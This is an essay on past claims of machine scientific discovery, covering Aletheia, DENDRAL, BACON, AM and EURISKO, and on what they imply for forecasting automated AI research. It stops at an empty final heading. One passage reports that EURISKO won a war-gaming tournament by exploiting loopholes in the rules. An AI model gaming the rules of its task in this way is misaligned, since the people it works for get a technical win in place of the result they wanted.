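# What past claims of machine scientific discovery teach about forecasting autonomous AI research

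## What does it take to say that a machine made a discovery?

Machine scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to search for laws, structures, substances or proofs that scientists would otherwise look for themselves. Herbert Simon introduced the idea of automating this work in 1966, and the first notable programs followed in the 1970s. DENDRAL inferred the structure of organic molecules from their formulas and mass spectra, and Bacon searched tables of measurements for numerical laws. Pat Langley, who wrote Bacon, gives this history in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024) and adds that many computer-enabled discoveries had appeared in refereed journals by the turn of the century. Robot laboratories came later, followed by AI scientist systems, which run several stages of research, from idea to report, with little human help.

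Later readers have often found that an announced result was less new than it first seemed, or that people had done more of the work. It therefore helps to distinguish a discovery claim, which is a public statement that a machine found something new, from what survives scrutiny.

In February 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reported that Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, had produced the content of a research paper "without any human intervention". That research paper calculates eigenweights, which are constants that govern a formula in arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had worked out some eigenweights but did not know how to get all of them in closed form. Aletheia found them using methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians.

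That announcement makes four claims at once:

- The calculation is correct.
- It is new.
- It matters to mathematicians.
- The machine found it by itself.

Any of the four can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. Somebody has to check the proof for correctness and search the literature for novelty, and experts in the field have to judge importance. The claim that the machine worked alone needs a record of what people did, which Feng and colleagues supply. A person asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one type of group, then a second, then a third, and received a correct solution each time. People had also posed the original problem, and a person wrote the final text, on the principle that only humans can answer for a paper's contents. So "without any human intervention" is a fair description of how Aletheia got from each prompt to a proof, but not of the whole research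 project.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, also separates scientific quality (whether the output deserves trust) from autonomy (whether the workflow is as autonomous as claimed).

### New to whom?

A result is novel if nobody knew it beforehand. If people already knew it and the machine merely lacked it, the machine made a rediscovery. Researchers often arrange rediscoveries on purpose, which is a cheap and sensible way to test a method. In one test of a drug-screening method, each "experiment" consisted of revealing to the algorithm a measurement from a public database. But Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, think it reasonable not to call a result a discovery if it looks new only because someone artificially limited what counted as known.

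Accidental rediscovery is harder to catch. *AutoResearch AI* points out that a result can look novel because the search of earlier work was incomplete or because the judge had not kept up with the field. Language models make the problem worse because they have absorbed much of the literature in training. Feng and colleagues distinguish independent rediscovery, where the system works out a solution that later proves to have been published already, from literature identification, where it finds the published solution. They read the system's logs to tell the two apart, but could not rule out "subconscious plagiarism", their term for reproducing something absorbed in training. They therefore treat their count of new results as an upper bound.

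Being new is also not enough to make a result a discovery. Raúl Valdés-Pérez, who built discovery programs for chemistry in the 1990s, defined discovery as "the generation of novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge". Coley and colleagues quote this definition, note that all its criteria are subjective, and decline to say precisely what "interesting" means. That seems right, but it means that no automatic check will ever determine whether a result matters.

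### Who did the work?

Autonomy is how much of the work, from choosing the question to judging the result, happened without human intervention. Coley and colleagues argue that autonomy, unlike mere automation, implies some decision-making and some adaptation to the unexpected. They compare a toy slot car, which sets its own speed round a fixed track, with a self-driving car, which has to cope with a city. They propose seven questions for judging autonomy: how broad the goal is, how constrained the search space is, how the system selects experiments, how far its search beats brute force, how the experiments get done, how the results get interpreted, and whether the outcome adds to general knowledge.

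*Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020), by the same three chemical engineers, applies these questions to fourteen systems. In most of them, an expert had defined one narrow numerical target for the algorithm to optimise. The systems did best at choosing the next experiment. In 2020, it was still mostly people who set the broad goals and drew the general conclusions.

Those seven questions measure degree. To apportion credit, we also need to know who did each part. The six questions below cover this division of labour, with answers for the eigenweights paper.

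| Question | Eigenweights paper |
|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People, who had left it open in earlier work |
| Who supplied the representation? | People posed it in the terms of arithmetic geometry; Aletheia brought in tools from another field |
| Who searched? | Aletheia |
| Who selected the results? | Aletheia's internal checker passed the answer; people picked this success out of a larger set of trials |
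| Who checked them? | Aletheia's internal checker, then the human author, who answers for the paper |
| Who said what they meant? | People |

A representation is the set of variables, concepts or language in which a problem reaches the machine, and it limits what the machine can find. In Langley's statement of the general discovery task, the data, knowledge of the domain, and a space of candidate categories, laws or models are all given, and the machine has to find the candidates that describe or explain the data. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) revives a related objection that Chalmers, French and Hofstadter raised against the programs of Simon, Langley and their collaborators. The programs succeeded, they argued, because the modellers worked with hindsight: they included only the relevant data and arranged it so that the program's rules of thumb would easily extract the right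 answer.

The objection is strongest against rediscoveries, because the modellers already knew the answer. When nobody knows the answer, people can still narrow the search space, but they cannot tailor it to the solution.

What would it look like for a machine to supply its own representation? Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer a fairly exact test. Take a family of problems and a fixed budget for searching. A new concept has to pay for itself across the family:

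length of its definition + total length of solutions using it < total length of solutions without it

It must also make some problems solvable within the budget that no search of that size could solve before. Cao and Yang grant that DreamCoder, a program that stores recurring fragments of code as reusable functions, does this in a limited way, with a fixed set of tasks and a supplied standard of success. They see no system that does it without those limits.

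To account for selection, we need to know how many attempts lie behind a reported number of successes. The eigenweights result came from a wider effort to test the system on research-level problems, and on most of those problems the system made no progress on its own. This doesn't diminish the proof, but it matters a good deal for predicting how the system will do on the next problem.

Checking depends on a verifier, meaning whatever decides that an output is right, whether that is a proof checker, an experiment, a score or an expert. The strictest verifiers are in mathematics. Lean, for example, is a language for writing proofs and a program that checks every step of them. Such a check can establish that a theorem follows from its premises, but someone still has to find out whether the theorem is new and important. In other fields, checking can take much longer, such as months of experiments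 for a biological hypothesis or years of trials for a drug candidate.

A system runs in a closed loop when its own results determine its next experiment or step. Aletheia does this on a small scale. One component drafts a solution, another checks it for flaws, and a third revises it, and the cycle repeats until the checker approves the solution or the attempts run out. A closed loop can be very narrow. Adam, a robot that tested what yeast genes do, chose among hypotheses about just 15 gene deletions, and people still carried some of the plates.

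*The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (Langley, 1998) identified five steps at which developers or users can influence a discovery program, and recommended such intervention as the best way to use one. This is good advice for a scientist who wants results, but a result that needed a skilled person at five steps gives a forecaster poor evidence of how the program would perform without that person.

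### Two published scales

Several researchers have tried to reduce all this to a scale of levels, like the one engineers use for self-driving cars. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) defines the top level, five, as producing scientific knowledge with no human intervention. Ross King, who co-wrote the paper and led the work on Adam, currently uses a scale with six levels.

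| Level | The system | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or optimising a given function | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
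| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses results and updates a model, within a preset question and experimental space | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions, within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
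| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Take no part in the discovery process |

King insists that the level measures only human intervention, and that capability (how well the system performs), generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk each need to be reported separately. A level 3 system may find something important while a level 5 system produces worthless results. A very capable system may also work under close supervision because the law or safety requires it.

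Feng and colleagues propose a different scheme, for mathematics only, with two axes. A letter gives the level of autonomy.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H | Primarily Human (secondary AI input) | People produce the core mathematics; any AI contribution is minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof |
| C | Human-AI Collaboration | Both contribute in an essential way |
| A | Essentially Autonomous | AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people remain responsible for the paper |

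A number then rates the result, whoever produced it.

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad contest or a doctoral student's exercise |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publication Grade | Publishable in a reputable, peer-reviewed research journal |
| 3 | Major Advance | Of the kind that appears in the top five general-interest journals |
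| 4 | Landmark Breakthrough | Of importance to a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

The eigenweights paper is rated A2. Feng and colleagues warn that level 2 is deliberately very broad, covering most of what professional mathematicians publish, and that the public should not take an A2 to mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

One difficulty with the scheme is that its number combines two of the four claims an announcement makes, novelty and significance. The abstract calls the axis "novelty", the table's heading calls it "Mathematical Significance", and the level names shift from novelty at the bottom to significance at the top. As a result, the lowest level mixes different kinds of result. Feng and colleagues rate several solutions A0 because they are new but slight, and give the same rating to one that they elsewhere list as a rediscovery.

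The other difficulty is that the letter A, for "essentially autonomous," is assigned regardless of who chose the problem. On King's scale the eigenweights work would be level 1, a bounded task that people defined and interpreted, or level 3 on a generous reading of Aletheia's internal loop. The same work is thus "essentially autonomous" on one scale and well short of the top on the other, so readers who see "autonomous" in an announcement need to know which scale the writer had in mind.

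### An invented example

Suppose a university leaves a system running for a month with no instruction except to do mathematics. The system invents a new kind of graph and proves 3,000 theorems about it. The Lean proof checker accepts every proof. The theorems are new, but any graduate student could have proved one in an afternoon, and nobody has a use for them.

A mathematician has spent six years on a famous conjecture and needs one more construction to prove it. She describes exactly what she needs and asks an ordinary AI model for it fifty times. She rejects forty-nine of the answers, but the fiftieth contains an idea that had not occurred to her. She uses it to finish the proof, which one of the top five mathematics journals accepts.

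The unattended system is at level 5 on King's scale and A0 on the mathematical one. (A strict reader might put it at level 4, because the definition of level 5 mentions *important* problems, even though the scale was meant to leave out significance.) The mathematician's model is at level 1 and C3. The university could truthfully announce 3,000 autonomous discoveries in the first case and only some machine assistance in the second, yet only the assisted result would interest other mathematicians. No single number would rank the two sensibly. Neither case shows that a machine can do important mathematics on its own. Showing that would require high autonomy and high significance in the same piece of work, along with the denominator.

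### Science in general and research on AI

AI that does science may work on yeast, catalysts or number theory. Automating AI research is narrower, since it means using AI systems to develop further AI systems. Forecasters often take results from science in general, such as a new proof or a robot chemist's catalyst, as a reason to expect that AI will soon improve AI. That inference may be sound, but it needs an argument about how similar the two kinds of work are.

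The best way to judge how closely AI research resembles another field is to compare how results are checked. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is formal, automatic and takes few resources, as in code, mathematics, algorithm design and simulation. Part of AI research is like this. A program runs or crashes, and a small model's score goes up or down within hours. Other parts look more like drug development. It may take an expensive training run to find out whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a very large one, and researchers have to judge for themselves whether a research direction deserves a year of a laboratory's effort, because no test suite can settle that.

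An indicator is an observation that should change one's probability that AI does science on its own. How much it should also change a forecast about AI research depends on which part of that research it resembles. A machine-checked proof is decent evidence that AI will get better at writing and speeding up training code, but much weaker evidence that AI can decide which model to train next. Conversely, AI could take over most of the programming in an AI laboratory and still be of little use to a biologist whose experiments take months.

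## Did DENDRAL and BACON discover laws, or were the laws prepared for them?

DENDRAL and BACON, the best-known discovery programs of the 1970s, worked on problems that people had set up for them. A companion program to DENDRAL found chemical rules that nobody had published, but BACON rediscovered laws that had been in textbooks for generations.

### DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL

DENDRAL grew out of an algorithm that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg devised in the 1960s for listing the possible structures of a molecule. The same atoms can often join in more than one way. For example, two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen can form either ethanol or dimethyl ether. Ten carbons and 22 hydrogens can form 75 structures, and 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319.

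A chemist can narrow these down with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records the masses of the charged fragments. Ethanol tends to break between its two carbon atoms, which leaves a fragment of mass 31. In dimethyl ether the oxygen sits between the carbons, so the molecule cannot break in that way and its spectrum has very little at 31. DENDRAL applied this kind of reasoning in four steps:

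1. It examined the spectrum for signs that particular groups of atoms were present or absent.
2. It generated the structures that had the right formula, obeyed the rules of chemistry and agreed with step 1.
3. It predicted the spectrum that each of these candidates would produce.
4. It ranked the candidates by how well the predicted spectrum matched the measured one.

Steps 1 and 3 depend on knowing where molecules break, and chemists supplied that knowledge. *Computer science research on scientific discovery* (Valdés-Pérez, 1996) credits DENDRAL with showing AI researchers that a program's performance came largely from specific knowledge of its subject, when most of them were working on clever methods of inference.

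Meta-DENDRAL produced such rules without extracting them from experts. Its input was a set of molecules of known structure, each with its spectrum. For each peak in a spectrum, the program listed the breaks in the molecule that could have produced it. It then looked for patterns shared by those breaks, starting with a very general pattern and adding detail about the neighbouring atoms as long as the detail helped explain the data. The ethanol example illustrates the sort of rule this can produce: a bond next to the carbon that carries the oxygen tends to break.

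*Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference. XXII* (Buchanan, Smith and colleagues, 1976) reported the results to chemists, including new rules for how several classes of ketoandrostanes (steroids with one or more carbon–oxygen double bonds) break up. Twenty years later, Valdés-Pérez listed these rules as an early case of a machine discovery published in a scientific journal. In *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery* (1997), the philosopher of science Lindley Darden agreed that the program had discovered new rules, and added that DENDRAL's makers built it to do a difficult job in current chemistry, not to imitate human thought.

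Neither of them is a chemist, and the chemists best qualified to confirm that the rules were new, including Carl Djerassi, had co-written the paper. The claim of novelty still looks reasonably sound, because the rules were published where other specialists could have objected. The evidence that the rules were important is weaker. In 1996 Valdés-Pérez still saw room for a program that "blows the lid off" a significant scientific problem, a phrase he took from Edward Feigenbaum, who had also co-written the paper.

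People did much of the work here too. Meta-DENDRAL could not add to the concepts it was given for describing atoms, bonds and breaks. But nobody yet knew the ketoandrostane rules, so people could not have tailored the concepts to them.

### How BACON reached Kepler's third law

BACON had a different purpose. In 1958, Herbert Simon and his colleagues proposed that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving, only on vaguer problems and with more persistence. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) describes BACON as a test of that idea. If a program with a few everyday rules of thumb could find a scientist's law from the same data, those rules would be enough to explain that part of the discovery.

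Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three basic rules:

- If X increases as Y increases, define the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
- If X increases as Y decreases, define the product XY and examine its values.
- If X is nearly constant, hypothesise that it always has this value.

Most of BACON's power comes from treating each new ratio or product as another measurement and applying the same rules to it again.

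Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table gives D in astronomical units, where the Earth's distance is 1, and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |

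A planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P, rise together, so BACON takes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those and gets D³/P². For all three planets, D³/P² is within a quarter of one per cent of 1, and BACON proposes that it is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

This search is small because there are only nine ways to divide D, D² or D³ by P, P² or P³. Anyone who suspected that one of these ratios was constant could try them all by hand.

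Black's law of heat was a better test. It gives the final temperature of two mixed liquids from their masses, their starting temperatures and what the liquids are. BACON varied one of these at a time. It found, for example, that the final temperature was a linear function of one starting temperature, and then treated the slope and intercept of that line as new quantities to explain. For the liquids themselves, it had only names such as "water" and "mercury", so it gave each substance a number based on slopes it had already found: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol.

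At first the numbers explained nothing, because they came from the same data they fitted. But when mercury replaced water in the first container, the new slopes lined up with the same numbers, which was not guaranteed. The numbers measured what the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black had called specific heat. Darden considers introducing such a property the most creative of BACON's abilities, and I think that is right, because ordinary curve fitting would not have produced it.

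Black's law is also better evidence because it was not among the three laws that Bradshaw and colleagues mainly used to debug the early versions. Those were Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Snell's law of refraction, so success on them is little evidence that the program would work on anything else.

### What people had done beforehand

*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, the 1979 paper on an early version of the program, claimed no new physics in its title. The dispute was over how much of the original discoveries the program had reproduced. Bradshaw and colleagues called Kepler's third law "a product of pure Baconian induction", meaning that Kepler drew it from the data without help from theory. If that is right, BACON did the essential part of what Kepler did.

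Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that BACON started from representations that people had coded by hand, so it skipped what they call high-level perception, which is making sense of complex data at an abstract level. They also argued that this process can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, so assuming that a separate module could supply the representations would not answer their objection.

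Mercury's figures show how much a ready-made representation can contain. In the older, Earth-centred astronomy, Mercury accompanies the Sun around the sky and has an average period of one year. The 0.241 in the table is the time Mercury takes to orbit the Sun, which makes sense only once someone has put the Sun at the centre. With a period of one year, Mercury's D³/P² would be 0.058, and BACON would have found no law.

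*A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, an OECD essay, calls BACON's rediscoveries controversial because the program fitted equations to data that people had in effect cleaned up, which was very different from Kepler's task. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the historian Albrecht Heeffer reports that BACON.1 received data on three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and that its makers admitted contriving these numbers to fit Kepler's third law exactly. BACON.3 received realistic distances, very close to Kepler's own, but instead of periods it received the angle between a planet and a fixed star as measured from the Sun, a position from which no astronomer has made observations.

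BACON.4 had even more help with the sine law of refraction, which describes how far light bends when it passes from one medium to another. The program received the sines of the angles instead of the angles, and finding out that the sines matter is much of the discovery. Three of the "sines" in the table that Heeffer reprints are greater than 1, which is impossible, so somebody must have calculated them from a formula.

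Real historical data would not have helped. For centuries the standard figures were Ptolemy's, and in his table for air and water the angle of refraction grows by 8 degrees, then 7.5, then 7, then 6.5, with each increase half a degree smaller than the last. Real measurements would not be so regular, so Ptolemy or a later editor had evidently adjusted them to fit an arithmetical pattern. A program that searched the table for regularities would have found that pattern and missed the sine law.

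Another of Heeffer's complaints is weaker. He points out that the three imaginary planets also fit the formula P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 0.6, and asks why BACON did not find that instead. But some quadratic will fit almost any three points, and a fourth planet is enough to show that it is wrong. A quadratic fitted to Mercury, Earth and Jupiter gives Saturn, at 9.54 astronomical units, a period of 33.5 years, while Kepler's law gives the correct 29.5. BACON's preference for simple products and ratios was a good one, although its makers already knew that it would work for Kepler's law.

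Kepler wrote that the idea for his third law came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May, after seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations. Heeffer concludes that Kepler began with mathematical proportions he expected to find in God's design and checked them against the data, which is the reverse of what BACON does. This fits Kepler's habits elsewhere, but Kepler never explained how he hit on this proportion, so both Heeffer's account and the view that he worked by pure induction remain conjectures. Langley and Zytkow concede that Ohm, Coulomb, Black and others also worked differently in detail from the programs.

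### Fourteen people with Kepler's numbers

The best evidence on Simon's side came from an experiment that predates the 1992 critique. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1989) gave fourteen people the distances and periods of the planets and asked them to find a law that summarised the numbers. The researchers did not say where the numbers came from or what the two variables meant, so nobody could recall the answer from a physics lesson. They tape-recorded the participants as they worked.

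Four of the fourteen found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The recordings showed them searching mainly through possible functions, with rules of thumb similar to BACON's. This is decent evidence for the psychological claim that people search in roughly this way, and that some of them reach the law without astronomical theory.

But the experiment also supports the critics. Four ordinary participants found in a laboratory the law that had taken Kepler years to find. It is much more likely that they had an easier problem than that they were better at this than Kepler. They had two columns of numbers with no irrelevant data, knew that there was a law to find, and had grown up with modern algebra. The step that BACON and the four participants performed was probably not what took Kepler so long.

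### How much of the objection survives

Valdés-Pérez thought it irrelevant to complain that a program did not choose its own variables or data, because all science relies on problems that somebody else has already solved. He has a point, since Kepler gets credit for the third law even though he relied on Brahe's observations. It is also unfair to say that BACON only worked with the concepts it was given, because it came up with specific heat. The case against BACON does not require the stronger claim by Chalmers and colleagues that perception and reasoning are inseparable even in principle.

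The complaint about hindsight still holds, because people posed the problem in a form that a short formula would solve. The best illustration comes from Bradshaw and colleagues themselves, who sketched a version of BACON that would start with the idea that heat is a conserved quantity, distinct from temperature. With that assumption, the form of Black's law follows almost by deduction, and the data serve only to show that specific heats are needed and to estimate them. They remark that the law then becomes so obvious that it is hard to see why able scientists had such trouble with it. Yet Fahrenheit's measurements had been available for decades before Black made sense of them.

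A program can do some of this preparation itself. BACON had little ability to find where a law stops holding, such as the temperature at which a liquid freezes. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, raised a temperature in ever larger steps until the law failed, then located the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval. People still told it which quantities to vary. Looking back in 2024, Langley found that most work on machine discovery still assumed the data were ready for processing, and that developers encoded the inputs to each program.

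A rediscovery like BACON's therefore shows that a search procedure is sufficient once someone has posed the problem, but leaves open whether the machine could have posed it. Forecasters need to know how many of a field's problems are already posed in a form that a program can search. Where there are many, as in the analysis of mass spectra, a program that cannot pose problems can still find new things, as Meta-DENDRAL did. Where the difficulty is deciding what to measure, even many more rediscoveries from prepared data would be weak evidence of progress. A program that built its own concepts would be more informative, which is why AM, a mathematics program of the same decade, attracted so much attention.

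## Why did AM and EURISKO seem to discover so much, and why did they stop?

Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford University in the mid-1970s. An earlier program of his, Beings, could write a copy of a well-known AI program from MIT but could do nothing else, because Lenat had supplied only the facts needed for that task. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes the lesson Lenat drew, that knowing where you want to go "makes it too easy to get there". Critics later made much the same complaint about BACON. To avoid this problem, Lenat gave AM no target. He planned to write down what a researcher in elementary mathematics might reasonably know, start the program and see what it produced.

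AM came up with the concept of prime numbers, but later it produced mostly nonsense. Its successor, EURISKO, won a national war-gaming tournament two years running, but few people built on either program. Lenat, who created AM, found the best explanation for why it succeeded at first and then stalled. EURISKO is harder to judge because outsiders could not examine its code for about forty years.

### From sets to prime numbers

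According to Lenat's doctoral thesis (1976), AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding something worthwhile to do next. It had no information about numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and estimated worth, and most of the slots began blank.

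The program kept an agenda of tasks, such as "find examples of set equality", ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. It took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied, and added any new tasks they generated. Some heuristics filled in blank slots in existing concepts, while others created new concepts with blank slots of their own.

AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. It made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. Suppose a program tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on until both lists run out. If you delete just the comparison of items, the remaining code tests only whether the lists run out together, that is, whether they have the same length, which is close to counting.

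The table shows one path from sets to number theory.

| Starting point | Rule of thumb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of two collections | If very few examples turn up, try a weaker test | "Has the same length as" |
| Same length | Build one standard form for everything the test treats as alike | A row of identical tokens for each length, which Lenat named "Numbers" |
| Operations on collections | Restrict a known operation to an interesting class | Addition and multiplication of numbers |
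| Multiplication | Study the inverse of an interesting function | Divisors |
| Divisors | Look at the extreme cases | Numbers with very few divisors, the primes |
| Addition | Restrict it to primes | Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |

Several of these steps come from *Discovery Systems* (1987) by Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT. His account differs slightly from the thesis, where AM finds primes by looking for numbers with the fewest divisors. In Haase's version, it finds them by noticing that some factorisations are pairs. Haase also writes that AM found the sums of primes to be exactly the even numbers, which cannot be right because 2 + 3 = 5. Either the program's conjecture was cruder than Goldbach's or the retelling is loose. In both cases, a reader who knows Goldbach's conjecture can easily fill in what is missing.

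Lenat's list of rediscoveries also includes the unique factorisation theorem, which holds that any number breaks down into primes in only one way. AM conjectured these results from examples and proved none of them. It also proposed studying numbers with as many divisors as possible, a subject on which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had worked sixty years earlier. In all, Lenat counted hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, but said that AM had found no "new-to-Mankind" mathematics purely on its own. The bolder claim was about autonomy, since AM seemed to have reached number theory from sets without anyone guiding it there.

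That looks weakest at the step to numbers. The rule that made this step, called CANONIZE, replaced every item in a list with the token T, so any list of three items became T T T. Haase points out that Lenat himself connected these rows with numbers, by naming them. CANONIZE also worked only once, because it could recognise just a few kinds of difference between lists, all fixed in advance, and a row of identical tokens had no structure left for it to work on. Lenat later said that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM started with the concept of a bag, a collection in which order is irrelevant but repeats count. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

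After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat told Johnson that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. He added some heuristics about numbers, but the share rose only slightly.

### What the thesis left out

In a 1984 case study of AI methodology, Ritchie and Hanna tried to work out from AM's published description how the program had got its results. They found its techniques obscure, though its performance was impressive.

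Lenat had described AM's control structure as a very simple loop that repeatedly took the top task from the agenda and tried to carry it out. "This is the whole control structure!" he wrote. Ritchie and Hanna argued that there had to be more to it, because some rules depended on what the program had already tried, and the loop had no evident way of handling that. Lenat had also embedded other rules in larger pieces of code instead of keeping them as separate items.

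The printed rules had gaps too. Lenat left out the opening conditions of many rules to avoid repetition, and others relied on terms he never defined. One applied if two expressions were "structurally similar", and another replaced a value with a "very similar" one. Deciding what counts as similar could be most of the work, so Ritchie and Hanna thought it quite possible that much of the real discovery took place in procedures nobody had explained.

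AM's Rule 2 raised the priority of any task involving whatever the user had recently mentioned. The user was Lenat, who knew number theory. If he recognised a row of T's as a number and typed something about numbers, AM would spend its time on them. Rule 2 gave AM no mathematical facts, but it let the user choose the direction of the work while AM appeared to be choosing it. Measuring how much this mattered would require comparing runs with and without the user's remarks. The results chapter of the thesis summarises what Lenat calls "a Good Run", which suggests that other runs went less well.

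In drafting a reply, Lenat granted most of the details and agreed with the general moral about reporting standards. He explained that the 243 printed rules corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very big. He stood by his account of the control structure and said that the complications lay in the rules. The obscure terms, he said, concerned the writing and testing of tiny Lisp programs, which he called a fundamental source of AM's power and had covered in earlier papers. This was a significant concession, because the thesis presented AM as a model of mathematical research, but much of its success came from a method of generating code that the thesis had barely described.

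### Why short programs looked like mathematics

Lenat developed that point with John Seely Brown of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They first presented the argument in a conference paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983). A longer version followed Ritchie and Hanna's critique in the same journal issue in 1984.

Lenat and Brown argued that AM was searching through short Lisp programs, many of which express ideas from elementary mathematics. Lisp grew out of a mathematician's notation for functions, so many basic mathematical ideas take only a line or two to write in it, and a random change to one has a fair chance of producing another. They conceded that any system that generated enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could read as concepts as sophisticated as AM's. They found this interesting in itself and proposed looking for other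 languages with the same property. But they also asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries, and at least part of it must come from the reader's interpretation.

Length matters because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with it. With 50 building blocks, there are 125,000 possible strings of three blocks and about 100 quadrillion strings of ten. If the useful ideas are mostly three blocks long, a program that makes small random changes will keep finding them. If they are ten blocks long, it will almost never find one without very good guidance.

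AM stopped discovering much because its new concepts took more and more code to define. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as AM built on its earlier results. Most random changes to half a page of code produce something useless. Lenat concluded that AM's success now looked "much more like a fluke."

It also predicts failure in any subject whose ideas are long when written in Lisp, and Lenat had already found this with heuristics themselves. In 1976 he tried to have heuristics modify other heuristics, so that AM's successor could invent the rules it needed for each new field. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he recalled. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts ran to more than a page of code. Over the next six years he broke them up into dozens of small, specialised slots, which cut the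 average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The same operations then began to produce good heuristics.

That is about as close as we get to an experimental test of the explanation, and it supports the explanation well, although Lenat judged the new heuristics himself and gives no before-and-after count. The thesis also reports that when Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there, but this is weak evidence against the explanation. Plane geometry is also elementary mathematics, and probably just as easy to express in short programs, so it was a poor test of whether the method would work on anything else.

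### EURISKO goes to war

EURISKO, the program with the broken-up heuristics, had its best-known success in Traveller, a science-fiction game. In the game's tournament, each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

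Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for rules to explain why the winner had won. The first changes were random, but later ones followed the rules it had found, such as a preference for nearly extreme choices. By the time Lenat wrote his paper, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computer time on this. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

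Lenat's fleet at the 1981 tournament in California had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Almost all his opponents brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5. After four exchanges the score was 46 ships to 1. One opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot.

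Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew. A lifeboat's survival in a simulated battle also led it to find that a tiny, very agile ship was practically impossible to hit. Lenat acknowledged that he had set out to win a tournament and had learned little that would apply to real navies.

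The organisers changed the rules for 1982. EURISKO produced a fleet of fast ships with no armour, and Lenat won again.

EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He therefore divided credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, and he noticed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

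The statement is unusually candid for a discovery claim. But the figure is a guess by someone with a stake in the result, and it seems to cover only the overnight runs. Lenat also chose the game, wrote the 146 concepts and supplied the first fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat himself explained to his opponent that EURISKO's unhittable ship could hold off defeat indefinitely while the rest of the fleet repaired itself, and the opponent gave up.

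### Later doubts and the recovered code

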